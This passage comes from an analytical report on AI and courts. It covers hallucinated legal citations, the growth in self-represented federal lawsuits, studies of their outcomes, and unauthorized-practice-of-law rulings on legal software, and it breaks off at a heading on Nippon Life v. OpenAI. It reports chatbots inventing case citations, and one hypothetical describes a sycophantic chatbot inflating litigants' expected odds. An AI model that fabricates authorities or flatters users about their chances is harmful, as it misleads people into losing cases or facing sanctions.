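Reported rates also depend on what researchers check the citations against. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* scored the same AI-written text twice, using two versions of a national legal registry derived ten weeks apart. The share of citations counted as false was 15 to 21 percent with one version and 0.1 to 1.1 percent with the other, and the ranking of the four AI systems changed too. When a registry is missing a real law, a citation to that law looks invented. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when they supposedly count the same thing.

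### Counting cases in court

The main record of AI-invented material that reaches the courts is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total had reached 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

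Self-represented litigants were responsible for about 60 percent of the 1,058 US cases in the database at the start of June 2026, and lawyers for the rest, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). When the database held 2,203 entries, Demir counted 933 in which someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support.

The numbers rose quickly for three years. Langham (2026) gives the US totals as 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025, followed by 668 in 2026 by late July. But the worldwide count has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports only 117 so far in the fourth, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to around 200. Some of the drop may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Still, after three declines in a row, the claim by Liu and colleagues in June 2026 that such filings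 were growing steadily looks out of date. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 955 documented US cases into the roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023 and gets one in 41,000. That figure is a poor estimate of the risk to someone who drafts a brief with a chatbot, because most of the 40 million cases probably contain no AI-written brief, and in many the defendant never filed anything. Clio also acknowledges that the count includes only errors that someone caught.

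Charlotin's database includes a case only if a judge notices the problem and writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. It probably misses much of what happens in eviction and debt cases. Most cases are in state courts, whose records are more scattered than federal court records. The database also doesn't include tenants who miss a deadline because of a chatbot's mistake.

For similar reasons, the 60 percent share does not prove that self-represented people make more of these errors per filing. Lou and Shin report that only 27 percent of federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019 had at least one self-represented party, but the database mixes federal and state cases, and self-represented people may use chatbots for drafting more often than lawyers do.

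Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and estimated that at least 146,932 references in 2025 alone were invented. Researchers could use the same approach to get a better count of invented citations in legal filings if they had a large, open collection of filings from state as well as federal courts.

### Why a low error rate still matters

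A filing can easily contain 20 citations. If each has a 1 percent chance of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.6 percent, it would be about 74 percent.

Citation errors in a filing are probably not independent, because the same model writes all the citations, often on the same obscure topic and with search either on or off throughout. An invented case may also come up again later in the document. The brief in *Mata* had six invented decisions, according to *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*.

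Clustering reduces the number of filings that contain a false citation. Suppose 100 filings have 20 citations each and 1 percent of the citations are false, for a total of 20. About 18 of the filings will contain at least one false citation if the errors are independent, but only two will if the errors come in groups of ten. So 18 percent is better read as a rough upper estimate of the share of filings affected at a 1 percent error rate, and people with unusual questions will face a higher risk than the average suggests.

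The number of false citations can also rise while models improve. If people file 1,000 AI-drafted documents with ten citations each, and 5 percent of the citations are false, there are 500 false citations. If a better model cuts the rate to 1 percent, but people file 5,000 documents with 20 citations each, there are 1,000. Liu and colleagues found that newer models do put more citations in each document. The fall in Charlotin's numbers during 2026 suggests that improvement may now be outpacing growth in use, though people may also be checking more carefully, partly because courts have begun to punish these errors.

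### Why laypeople have more trouble checking

Many self-represented people don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and courts have said so in several decisions that Liu and colleagues cite. A citation with a volume, a page and a year looks like proof that someone has done the research. Lou and Shin add that people are more likely to believe a false answer when it confirms what they already believed about the law.

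People without lawyers who want to check citations have worse tools than lawyers do. Lawyers generally subscribe to Westlaw or Lexis, which include citators. Without a subscription, a single search can cost up to $100, according to Liu and colleagues. CourtListener is free, but its lookup page handles one citation at a time, so a filing with 20 citations takes 20 lookups. CourtListener also failed to find about 10 percent of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from federal appeal briefs, nearly all filed before ChatGPT existed. Most of the citations it missed used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. A layperson who gets no result can't easily tell whether the case is fake or just missing from the database, and may delete a good citation.

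Finding a case is also easier than interpreting it. A layperson may not recognize that a helpful paragraph comes from a dissent, or that the court was only repeating one side's argument before rejecting it. Asking the chatbot to check its own work is risky. In an Indiana federal case in Charlotin's database, a self-represented plaintiff got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index," which contained more hallucinations.

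Some of these errors can be fixed. Hicks explains that users can connect several popular AI assistants to CourtListener so that the assistants look up real cases. Canada's free public database, CanLII, covers judgments from all the country's courts, and one tribunal has remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search." No free service in the United States is complete enough to make checking that simple.

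## What happens to cases filed with AI help

The number of people who sue in US federal court without a lawyer has nearly doubled since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and AI is probably one of the reasons. Complaints that look AI-written cite more law than other complaints by self-represented people, but judges dismiss them more often. AI may be ruining good cases, or the people who use it may have weaker claims to begin with. The three large studies of these filings can't separate the two explanations.

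### More plaintiffs without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analyzed about 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions and mass litigation over things like product recalls. For almost two decades, about 11 percent of these cases had a party without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4 percent in the fiscal year ending September 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024 and 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) counted only plaintiffs and found a similar rise, to 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

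Nearly all the growth came from people who brought cases. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 19,705 cases a year from fiscal 2015 to 2022, and 39,167 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. One would expect this if AI made it easier to sue, since defendants don't choose to be in court.

Shah and Levy also sorted 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before ChatGPT, calling the types where this was common "simple" and the rest "complex." The self-represented share rose sharply in simple cases, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and barely changed in complex ones, such as patents and product liability. The labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a case is, though, because racketeering and antitrust suits count as simple.

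Vermont is an example of how AI can increase court filings. Before 2022, self-represented people filed about 45 federal cases a year there, but in fiscal 2024 they filed 1,121. Nearly all the growth came from immigrants who asked the court to make the immigration agency decide their delayed applications. Online groups had begun sharing instructions for these suits in 2023. One Reddit user who wrote a widely read guide drafted the petition with Microsoft's Copilot, then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Vermont is unusual because applicants from elsewhere chose its small, fast court. Excluding it hardly changes the national results.

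### How much of the rise comes from AI

Shah and Levy do not claim to have measured AI's effect, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, which left no group without it for comparison. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses prisoners as a rough substitute for such a group, presumably a good one because most prisoners can't easily use a chatbot. A change in a court's fees or record-keeping would affect both prisoners and non-prisoners, so comparing the two removes the effect of such changes.

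Across 89 federal districts, the self-represented share of non-prisoner cases rose 6.6 percentage points between fiscal 2022 and 2025, relative to the self-represented share of prisoner petitions. The prisoners' share was already falling by about 0.2 points a year before ChatGPT, and adjusting for the difference in trends between the two groups lowers the estimate to 5.7 points.

Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group. About 90 percent of their petitions already came from people without lawyers, so that share had little room to rise. It fell slightly, which accounts for roughly 1.4 points of the 6.6-point difference between the two groups' changes. The non-prisoner share rose by the other 5.2 points, from 11.6 to 16.8 percent. The comparison also can't rule out causes that affect only people outside prison.

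Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes two such causes. One is rising household debt, which leaves people unable to afford lawyers. The other is the federal government's retreat from consumer protection and civil rights enforcement in 2025, which left people to sue on their own.

The debt explanation is the weaker of the two. People who fall behind on debts get sued, but the number of defendants without lawyers went down. Debt could still keep plaintiffs from hiring lawyers, but then one would also expect more filings in small claims court, which is cheap. Zhang and colleagues found no such rise in California, where the small claims form is one page long and lawyers generally can't appear. The growth was greatest where plaintiffs have to write a complaint. In civil rights cases, for example, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 26 to 38 percent.

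The retreat from enforcement is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because the biggest jump came in fiscal 2025 and civil rights cases were a large part of it. The retreat can't explain the rise in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration, but by then the rise relative to prisoners was only 1.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, a company that makes AI benchmarks, and their paper cites three of the company's benchmarks. The court results come from public records and don't depend on those benchmarks.

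The text of the complaints provides more direct evidence. Shah and Levy used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to check 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share it flagged then rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. Because each year's sample had only 200 complaints, the true figure for 2026 could be anywhere from about 13 to 24 percent.

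The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and self-represented people, and lawyers' complaints are probably overrepresented. The share of self-represented people who use AI is therefore likely higher than the 18 percent, which covers both groups. Georgetown Law wrongly describes all the complaints as filed by self-represented people.

Detectors also have trouble with legal writing, which is full of stock phrases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a test in which one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. It is reassuring that Shah and Levy's detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints. Their detector seems more likely to miss AI use than to flag it wrongly, and it can't identify cases where a chatbot only advised someone to sue.

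AI very likely accounts for some of the rise, given the timing of the increase and the types of case involved. These data are not enough to determine whether it accounts for a third of the rise or nearly all of it.

### More paper, similar results

In the 54 districts with full records, Shah and Levy counted the entries that self-represented cases added to the docket, the court's list of filings and orders in a case, in their first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, the total per court was 158 percent above its average before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87 percent (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58).

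Paperwork also grew by 23 percent in cases where everyone had a lawyer, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Despite the extra paperwork, self-represented cases took as long to end as they did before the pandemic.

The results hardly changed either. Shah and Levy looked at cases that ended within 180 days:

| How the case ended | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed it | 60% | 63% |
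| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Losses and dismissals together fell from 79 to 76 percent, a small improvement at most. Georgetown Law points to the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as signs that people may be doing better, but dismissals rose too, and a dismissal is usually a defeat for a plaintiff.

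These figures cover all self-represented cases, with or without AI. Cohen-Sasson tried to separate the two by examining 12,842 complaints from civil rights cases and cases under other federal statutes. He flagged a complaint if it ranked high enough on three features combined: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also meet this test. After subtracting that baseline, Cohen-Sasson estimates that 13.9 percent of recent complaints not written on a court's standard form show signs of AI drafting.

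The flagged complaints had about 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the unflagged ones. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged cases and 53.6 percent of the unflagged ones. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (48 percent, compared with 39 percent).

Plaintiffs won 3 of 47 judgments (6.4 percent) in flagged cases and 28 of 333 (8.4 percent) in the others. That is far too few to detect a difference unless it is very large.

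One plausible reason for the extra dismissals is that chatbots are better at law than at gathering the facts of a case. Federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, so more citations don't help if the plaintiff never says who did what and when. Chatbots often fail to ask for these facts.

### Why the dismissal gap doesn't show that AI hurts a case

The gap in dismissal rates could arise even if AI never harmed anyone's chances. Suppose 100 people file with AI. Sixty of them would have sued anyway, and judges dismiss 54 percent of their cases, the same rate as for cases filed without AI. The other 40 have weaker claims and sue only because AI made it easy, and judges dismiss 72 percent of their cases. The overall dismissal rate is then 61 percent, almost exactly what Cohen-Sasson found.

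The same reasoning applies to the stable results in Shah and Levy's data. If many of the new claims were weak, results should have become worse. They may have stayed stable because AI improved the average case enough to make up for the weak claims, or because the new claims are about as strong as the old ones.

Cohen-Sasson's flag is also only a guess about who used AI. It probably misses a plaintiff who researched her case with a chatbot but wrote the complaint in her own words, or one who told the chatbot to write plainly. Cohen-Sasson takes it as support that the flag rises and falls with ChatGPT's user numbers, but almost anything that grew steadily from 2023 to 2025 would have passed that check.

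The two groups may also differ in where they sued. About 33 percent of complaints in the Tenth Circuit, which includes Colorado and Utah, were flagged, compared with 15 percent in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. If courts with more AI use also happen to dismiss more cases, that alone would widen the gap.

Unfinished cases probably make AI help look worse than it is. Dismissals tend to come earlier than settlements and trials. Because AI use has been growing, complaints flagged for AI use are newer on average, so the data are still missing more of their later, possibly better outcomes.

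Cohen-Sasson's dismissal figures leave out settlements and cases that plaintiffs dropped voluntarily, and court records rarely show what anyone received. The data therefore don't show when a plaintiff did well by taking a payment and dropping the case. Similarly, an immigrant in Vermont might sue over a delayed application, get a decision from the agency two months later and withdraw the suit, having gotten everything they asked for without winning a judgment.

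None of the three studies is a randomized trial. In a trial, researchers would randomly choose which people with similar legal problems to offer AI help, then follow everyone's case to the end, including people who never filed. Cohen-Sasson calls for experiments with laypeople. Trials in Los Angeles will settle the question only if they measure what happened in court, not just whether users liked the help.

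Researchers have already run randomized trials of human legal help. In 2013, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy published one on limited legal assistance in a Massachusetts court. Shah and Levy cite it as evidence that legal help improves results, while Cohen-Sasson cites it as a warning that superficial help often doesn't. Both can be right, because full representation by a lawyer differs greatly from a little help with paperwork. A chatbot that drafts a complaint is closer to the latter.

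### Who is new and who has left a lawyer

Zhang and colleagues use a simple model of the choice to sue. A person with a claim can hire a lawyer, sue alone or drop the matter. The model has six quantities:

- *v* is what the claim is worth if the person wins.
- *L* and *S* are the chances of winning with a lawyer and alone.
- *p* is the lawyer's fee.
- *d* is the cost of the effort of drafting, in dollars.
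- *a* is the fraction of that effort that AI saves.

Hiring a lawyer is worth *Lv − p* on average, suing alone is worth *Sv − (1 − a)d*, and dropping the matter is worth nothing. The person picks the option worth the most. Suing alone is therefore the best choice when the claim is worth at least *(1 − a)d / S* and at most *(p − (1 − a)d) / (L − S)*.

Suppose the chance of winning is 0.6 with a lawyer and 0.2 without one. The lawyer charges $5,000, and drafting without one takes $1,000 worth of effort. Without AI, filing alone has the highest expected payoff for claims worth between $1,000 / 0.2 = $5,000 and ($5,000 − $1,000) / 0.4 = $10,000. If AI cuts the effort by 80 percent, to $200, the range widens to between $200 / 0.2 = $1,000 and ($5,000 − $200) / 0.4 = $12,000.

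| Value of the claim | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Drops it | Drops it |
| $1,000 to $5,000 | Drops it | Sues alone |
| $5,000 to $10,000 | Sues alone | Sues alone |
| $10,000 to $12,000 | Hires a lawyer | Sues alone |
| Over $12,000 | Hires a lawyer | Hires a lawyer |

The newcomers, who have claims of $1,000 to $5,000, gain because they would otherwise have gotten nothing. People with claims of $10,000 to $12,000, who switched from a lawyer to AI, also gain, but less obviously. Someone with an $11,000 claim becomes much less likely to win, and their expected recovery falls from $6,600 to $2,200. But they also save $4,800 in costs, so they come out $400 ahead on average.

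AI help can also add lawsuits without adding wins. Suppose 40 people who would not otherwise have sued do so with AI, and 20 others use AI instead of a lawyer. The first group wins 8 cases. The second group wins 4, but would have won 12 with lawyers. Total wins stay at 12, while the courts have 40 more cases. In reality, small claims are probably much more common than large ones, in which case total wins would rise.

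The model's biggest weakness may be its assumption that people know their chances of winning. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot convinces people that they have a 40 percent chance of winning alone, when it is still 20 percent. The largest claim they would bring without a lawyer then rises from $12,000 to $24,000. Someone with a $20,000 claim sues alone, expecting to net $7,800. The true expected value is $3,800, and hiring a lawyer would have raised it to $7,000. False confidence costs this person $3,200, four times the $800 that AI saves in drafting.

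The model also leaves out court fees. Adding the $405 federal filing fee raises the smallest claim worth filing with AI from $1,000 to about $3,000, making the fee a bigger obstacle than the writing. The model also fits poorly when a lawyer takes a share of the winnings instead of a fee, because the client pays nothing up front.

The filing counts suggest that most of the new self-represented plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued. In Cohen-Sasson's data, self-represented plaintiffs filed about 2,270 more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, while cases filed with lawyers fell by about 1,020. Even if that entire drop came from people switching to suing without a lawyer, it would explain less than half of the increase. Shah and Levy caution that the drop could understate switching, because new clients may have replaced those who left their lawyers.

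Flagged complaints were also more likely to come from first-time plaintiffs (79 versus 70 percent), so the surge isn't due only to a few habitual litigants writing faster. "First-time" means only that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in Cohen-Sasson's sample.

### Tenants and debtors in state courts

Unlike these federal plaintiffs, most people with an eviction or debt case are defendants in state court, and they often answer on a form. The choice model doesn't fit them, because a tenant who does nothing could lose her home. Dismissal rates also mean something different here, because a tenant wins when a judge dismisses the eviction case against her.

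Some defendants could probably benefit just from responding to the lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases that ended in default judgments in the Los Angeles court. In 4 percent, the creditor's papers had defects so serious that the court should not have granted the judgment. In 10 percent, inconsistencies called for a smaller judgment. A debtor who had asked a chatbot to compare the amounts in the papers might have caught some of these problems without knowing any case law.

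Evidence about AI use in state courts is only starting to appear. Stanford researchers studied complaints from four state courts, using filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI-written text. According to Stanford HAI, the share of examined Santa Clara County complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases. The increase was steepest among self-represented people, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

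Filings that got people in trouble for citing invented cases are probably cruder than most AI-assisted filings, so this method may miss careful users. It also covers only complaints, which plaintiffs write, so it can't measure how many tenants or debtors used AI to answer one.

State courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that administrators don't know whether AI is the cause. AI seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the self-represented share of federal cases had not yet changed in fiscal 2023 and contract disputes drove the growth in state courts. Those disputes include debt collection cases, which are usually filed by companies.

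### Successes, and who bears the costs

Lynn White lost an eviction trial despite an attorney's help, then won the appeal with AI. This is among the strongest reported successes. None of the three federal studies covers the case, because White was a defendant in a state court. It shows that AI can help a layperson win a hard case, but not how often this happens. White might also have won with a different lawyer, and people who use a chatbot and lose rarely make the news.

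Others value AI mainly because it lets them take part in a case. Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google who is suing with his son over the treatment of Asian American applicants, told Law360 that AI is "a game changer" for people who speak English as a second language. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that he has had some early success. Zhong's job makes him an unusual self-represented litigant, but many tenants and debtors face the same language barrier.

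Cohen-Sasson argues that being heard has value even for people who lose, because a court has considered their grievance. This seems right for someone who gets a hearing or a reasoned decision, but less convincing for the many plaintiffs whose cases end before the defendant answers, especially if a chatbot led them to expect a payout.

More cases can also mean more good results, even if the chance of success in each case stays the same. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 per quarter, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. Whether the extra settlements justify the extra dismissals depends on what the settlements were worth. Some plaintiffs probably recovered money they were owed, while some defendants probably paid a little to end a weak case.

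The poorest plaintiffs seem to have gained too, but less than others. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42 to 36 percent. But the total number of self-represented plaintiffs grew so much that the number with a waiver still rose by roughly 30 percent.

The extra filings take up court staff and judges' time, and only Congress can add federal judges. So far, however, cases take no longer than before. Many judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026).

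Opposing parties may have a stronger complaint, because a defendant usually has to pay a lawyer to respond even to a hopeless lawsuit. AI has made such lawsuits much cheaper to write than to answer. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), attorneys describe a wave of suits against mortgage companies, with invented citations and long-discredited arguments. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers at Stradley Ronon advise companies to assess such claims early to keep costs down. These lawyers defend companies, so they have reason to stress the problem, and neither account measures what the suits cost.

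Companies can also use AI to sue. Georgetown Law objects to describing self-represented people as a burden when a handful of companies file most predatory debt lawsuits and count on winning by default. If AI makes those suits cheaper to file in bulk, debtors will bear the cost, and they are much less able than a mortgage company to pay a lawyer to respond.

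## When software counts as practicing law without a license

The ban on the unauthorized practice of law is the oldest control on legal help and potentially the most drastic, because it could stop a company from giving advice at all. US courts have applied it to software several times, usually because a program chose or filled in legal documents for a customer. A federal judge in Chicago, hearing an insurance company's lawsuit against OpenAI, may be among the first to decide whether a chatbot's advice counts as practicing law.

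### Who makes and enforces the rules

Every state has its own rules on the unauthorized practice of law. The state's highest court usually has the final say on what counts as practicing law, and the legislature adds statutes and penalties. The definitions are broad. In 1933, the Illinois Supreme Court included preparing "legal instruments of all kinds" and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Nippon Life (2026), the insurer in the Chicago case, quotes that passage in its complaint. Nearly everything a chatbot does for a tenant fits the description, though the tenant may not be anyone's client.

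According to the Illinois State Bar Association, the Illinois commission that disciplines lawyers can also prosecute people who never had a license, and the attorney general takes cases involving consumer fraud. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *705 ILCS 205/1*, part of the Attorney Act, unlicensed practice is contempt of court. A judge can order the offender to stop, impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000 and award actual damages. An order to stop would affect a large AI company far more than a $5,000 penalty. In California, unlicensed practice is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail.

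The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) argues that differences between states' rules and enforcement discourage companies from building legal tools for the public. General-purpose chatbots answer legal questions in every state anyway. So far, the rules have probably hindered small makers of purpose-built legal tools more than they have hindered OpenAI.

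People may do their own legal work, however badly, because the rules restrict only work done for others, including friends. One *ISBA Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*, from the Illinois State Bar Association, cites an earlier ruling on corporate forms from the state government. Under that ruling, a layperson may fill in and file the forms, but anyone who advises that person on how to do it is helping with unauthorized practice. Kalish writes that the Chicago case would be "open-and-shut" if a friend had given Graciela Dela Torre the help that ChatGPT allegedly gave her.

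The usual justification is that a friend's mistake harms the person who relied on it, whereas people who misjudge their own case bear the consequences themselves. Officials seldom pursue friends who help for free, though, and the National Center for State Courts points out that many people have long turned first to friends and family for help. Some statutes don't cover free help. Missouri's applies only to paid work, so it might not cover the free version of a chatbot either.

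### Whom the rules protect

Lawyers have traditionally defended the rules as protection for the public, and the early history partly supports them. In the first half of the 1800s, many states let almost anyone practice law. New Hampshire extended the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842. Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), which Kalish describes, the state's Supreme Court refused to accept a legal brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The court said the license requirement protected the litigant against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders."

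The argument that these rules protect lawyers' trade rests on later history. Toward the end of the nineteenth century, lawyers did more work outside court, such as drafting contracts, and corporations began to compete for it. Illinois banned corporations from practicing law in 1917. Bar associations, which are lawyers' own organizations, have pushed for enforcement ever since. For example, the state bar's task force on unauthorized practice first proposed giving the disciplinary commission power over people without a license (Illinois State Bar Association, 2011). The Illinois State Bar Association (2010) also filed a brief arguing that nonlawyers who represent others at administrative hearings are practicing law. That case arose from the state's unemployment insurance law, an area where few people can afford a lawyer.

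None of this proves a selfish motive, since lawyers may also be the first to see the damage that bad advice does. The source of the complaints would be better evidence. In a 1981 survey of enforcement authorities, the Stanford law professor Deborah Rhode found that very few cases came from customers who had been harmed.

A class action against LegalZoom, a website that prepares wills and other documents, also fits the trade account. LegalZoom pointed out that no customer had alleged a faulty document. According to ElderLawAnswers' *Missouri Court Certifies Unauthorized Practice of Law Class-Action Against LegalZoom*, the judge replied that this made no difference, because the claim was that LegalZoom had broken the law simply by selling customized legal services. Supporters of licensing can reasonably answer that heirs may discover a defect in a will only after the customer has died, so it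 makes sense to check the drafter in advance.

Both accounts seem partly right. Under either one, the quality of a chatbot's advice has little to do with whether it breaks the rules against unlicensed practice. A chatbot that gives a tenant the right deadline and the right defense is at least as legally exposed as one that gets both wrong.

### From books to software

Norman Dacey, an estate planner without a law license, published *How to Avoid Probate!* in 1965. The book consisted mostly of forms that readers could use to pass on property without going through a court. The New York County Lawyers' Association sued, and an appeals court ruled that Dacey was practicing law. New York's highest court reversed that ruling in 1967 because Dacey had written for the public at large and had no personal contact or relationship of confidence and trust with any reader. The relationship test comes from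 the 1967 decision, which is also why legal self-help books are generally lawful.

Marilyn Brumbaugh ran a secretarial service in Florida and prepared divorce papers for $50. In 1978, the Florida Supreme Court allowed her to sell blank forms and type in what customers had written down, but not to ask or answer questions about which forms they needed, how best to fill them in or where to file them. The court distinguished the clerical work of typing from the legal work of choosing the content.

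Software made it harder to tell what counts as practicing law. Quicken Family Lawyer, which Parsons Technology sold in the 1990s, asked users questions, then selected a form and adapted it to their answers. A Texas committee that polices the unauthorized practice of law sued. In January 1999, a federal judge ruled that the program went beyond a book of forms and that selling it was unauthorized practice. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted books, forms and software that "clearly and conspicuously" warn that they are no substitute for an attorney's advice. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, then vacated the ruling, according to a law review comment by Schindler. The decision is no longer a precedent, but the judge's reasoning shows how a court could treat a program that questions its users.

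The first appeals court ruling against a legal program to remain in force is the Ninth Circuit's *In Re Jayson Reynoso* (2007). The case concerned Frankfort Digital Services, whose website prepared bankruptcy petitions. Goldman's *Bankruptcy Expert System is Practice of Law* quotes the site as telling customers that its Ziinet program "is an expert system and knows the law." The program determined where to put each piece of information in the petition, selected which property to protect from creditors and added the legal citations. The site also sold tips on hiding a bankruptcy from credit bureaus. Applying California law, the judges held that the company had practiced law by giving automated but personalized counsel. They limited the holding to the facts of the case, including the site's claims of expertise.

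Frankfort had already lost in another court. In the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, a 2002 decision about the same website, the company admitted that it had practiced law without a license. The website's customers could let the program select their property exemptions automatically. That choice can determine whether someone keeps a car after a bankruptcy, so a judge could reasonably call it legal work.

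LegalZoom's program resembled Parsons Technology's, but the company delivered a finished document. In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), a federal judge in Missouri distinguished between the blank forms that anyone could download from the website and the service that asked customers questions and used their answers to produce a will or business papers. *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (Balasubramani, 2011) quotes an advertisement in which LegalZoom promised customers of the second service that "we'll prepare your legal documents." Employees, some of them not lawyers, checked the answers for gaps, inconsistencies and spelling mistakes, according to Quimbee's *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc.*

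The judge let the customers' claim go ahead, except for the part about patent and trademark applications, which federal law governs. The judge wrote that using a program instead of pen and paper "does not change the essence of the transaction." LegalZoom settled before a jury could decide, so *Janson* shows only that a jury could have found that the company practiced law.

### A different answer in Germany

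German courts ultimately reached the opposite result on a similar product. Smartlaw, a service of the publisher Wolters Kluwer, asked customers questions and assembled a contract from their answers. The Hamburg bar sued. A lower court banned the service in 2019, but an appeals court lifted the ban, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld that decision in September 2021.

Under German law, a legal service is an activity in another person's concrete affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. The court accepted that Wolters Kluwer did more than sell software, since it also used the software to produce the contracts. But the company had written the clauses in advance for typical situations. Like a handbook of forms, the program did not account for anything unusual about a customer's circumstances, so customers did not expect anyone to examine their individual case.

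The program's fixed rules counted in Wolters Kluwer's favor, but in *Reynoso* similar rules counted against Frankfort because they determined choices that a lawyer would otherwise have made for the debtor. The products also differed, since a customer who orders a standard contract usually has no dispute yet, while Frankfort's customers were about to file in court and could lose property.

The German court's decision in *Smartlaw* would probably not protect a chatbot like OpenAI's. The chatbot has no clauses written in advance for tenants who owe $1,500. It shapes its answer around whatever the tenant types, including the unusual details, which is close to what the court said Smartlaw did not do.

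### A chatbot that drafts a tenant's answer

US courts have mostly used three tests for legal practice: whether someone applied the law to a particular person's facts, whether there was a relationship of trust, and whether someone chose or drafted a legal document for another person. For the Los Angeles tenant from the earlier sections, who is behind on rent and has to answer her landlord's lawsuit, the results depend on how much the chatbot does for her.

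| What the chatbot does | Applies law to her facts? | Relationship of trust? | Chooses or drafts a document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what an answer is | No | No | No |
| Puts the defenses she names into the court's form | No | No | No, this is typing |
| Asks what she owes and tells her which defense to raise | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Also fills in the form for her | Yes | Arguable | Yes |

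The tests give the same result for the first two rows but different results for the other two. In the third row, the chatbot has compared her debt with the city's limit and recommended a defense, which is legal advice by the usual definition, but it has not worked on a document. A court that looks mainly at drafting might not count this as practicing law. In the fourth row, the chatbot would be practicing law under the drafting test as well, but OpenAI could still cite *Dacey* and argue that nobody at the company has any relationship with her.

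The relationship test is the hardest to apply. The tenant tells the chatbot things she might not tell her family and gets a reply written for her. For her, this is much closer to seeing a lawyer than to reading Dacey's book, but no person has promised her loyalty or even knows about her. The company may be practicing law if the test depends on what she reasonably believes, but may not be if it depends on what the company has agreed to do, because its terms tell users not to rely on the answers as professional advice.

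In *Brumbaugh*, the Florida court told Brumbaugh not to ask questions in order to choose the right form. The safest reply to this tenant begins with such questions about her papers, so a chatbot that asks them looks more like an unlicensed lawyer than a chatbot that skips them does.

California has a similar rule for people. It registers nonlawyers who help tenants with eviction papers for a fee, but they may not recommend forms or defenses. A judge who held a chatbot to this standard would allow the second row of the table and forbid the third. In Texas, the 1999 exemption might cover all four rows if the chatbot displays a prominent enough warning, although legislators wrote it with programs like Quicken Family Lawyer in mind. Such exemptions and free-speech challenges could also change the outcome in other states.

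### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

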